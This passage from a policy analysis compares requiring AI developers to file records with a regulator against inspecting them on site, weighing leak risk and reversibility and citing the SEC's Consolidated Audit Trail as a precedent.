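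Higher benefits favour filing only because the example assumes that inspectors miss a tenth of the record's value. If they missed nothing, raising that value would help both designs equally, and inspection would remain the better choice at the original leak risk. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous could therefore support either making developers file their records or paying for better inspections.

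The two designs also differ in how easily a regulator can correct a mistake. A regulator that starts with inspection can demand filing later, but if it starts with filing and a record is stolen, it cannot undo the theft. The SEC started with filing when it required the Consolidated Audit Trail to hold sensitive personal data, such as social security numbers, and from 2020 it allowed the exchanges to remove such data in stages. Supporters of wide reporting can reply that a disaster also cannot be reversed, and that a regulator waiting for proof that inspection is failing may get that proof too late.
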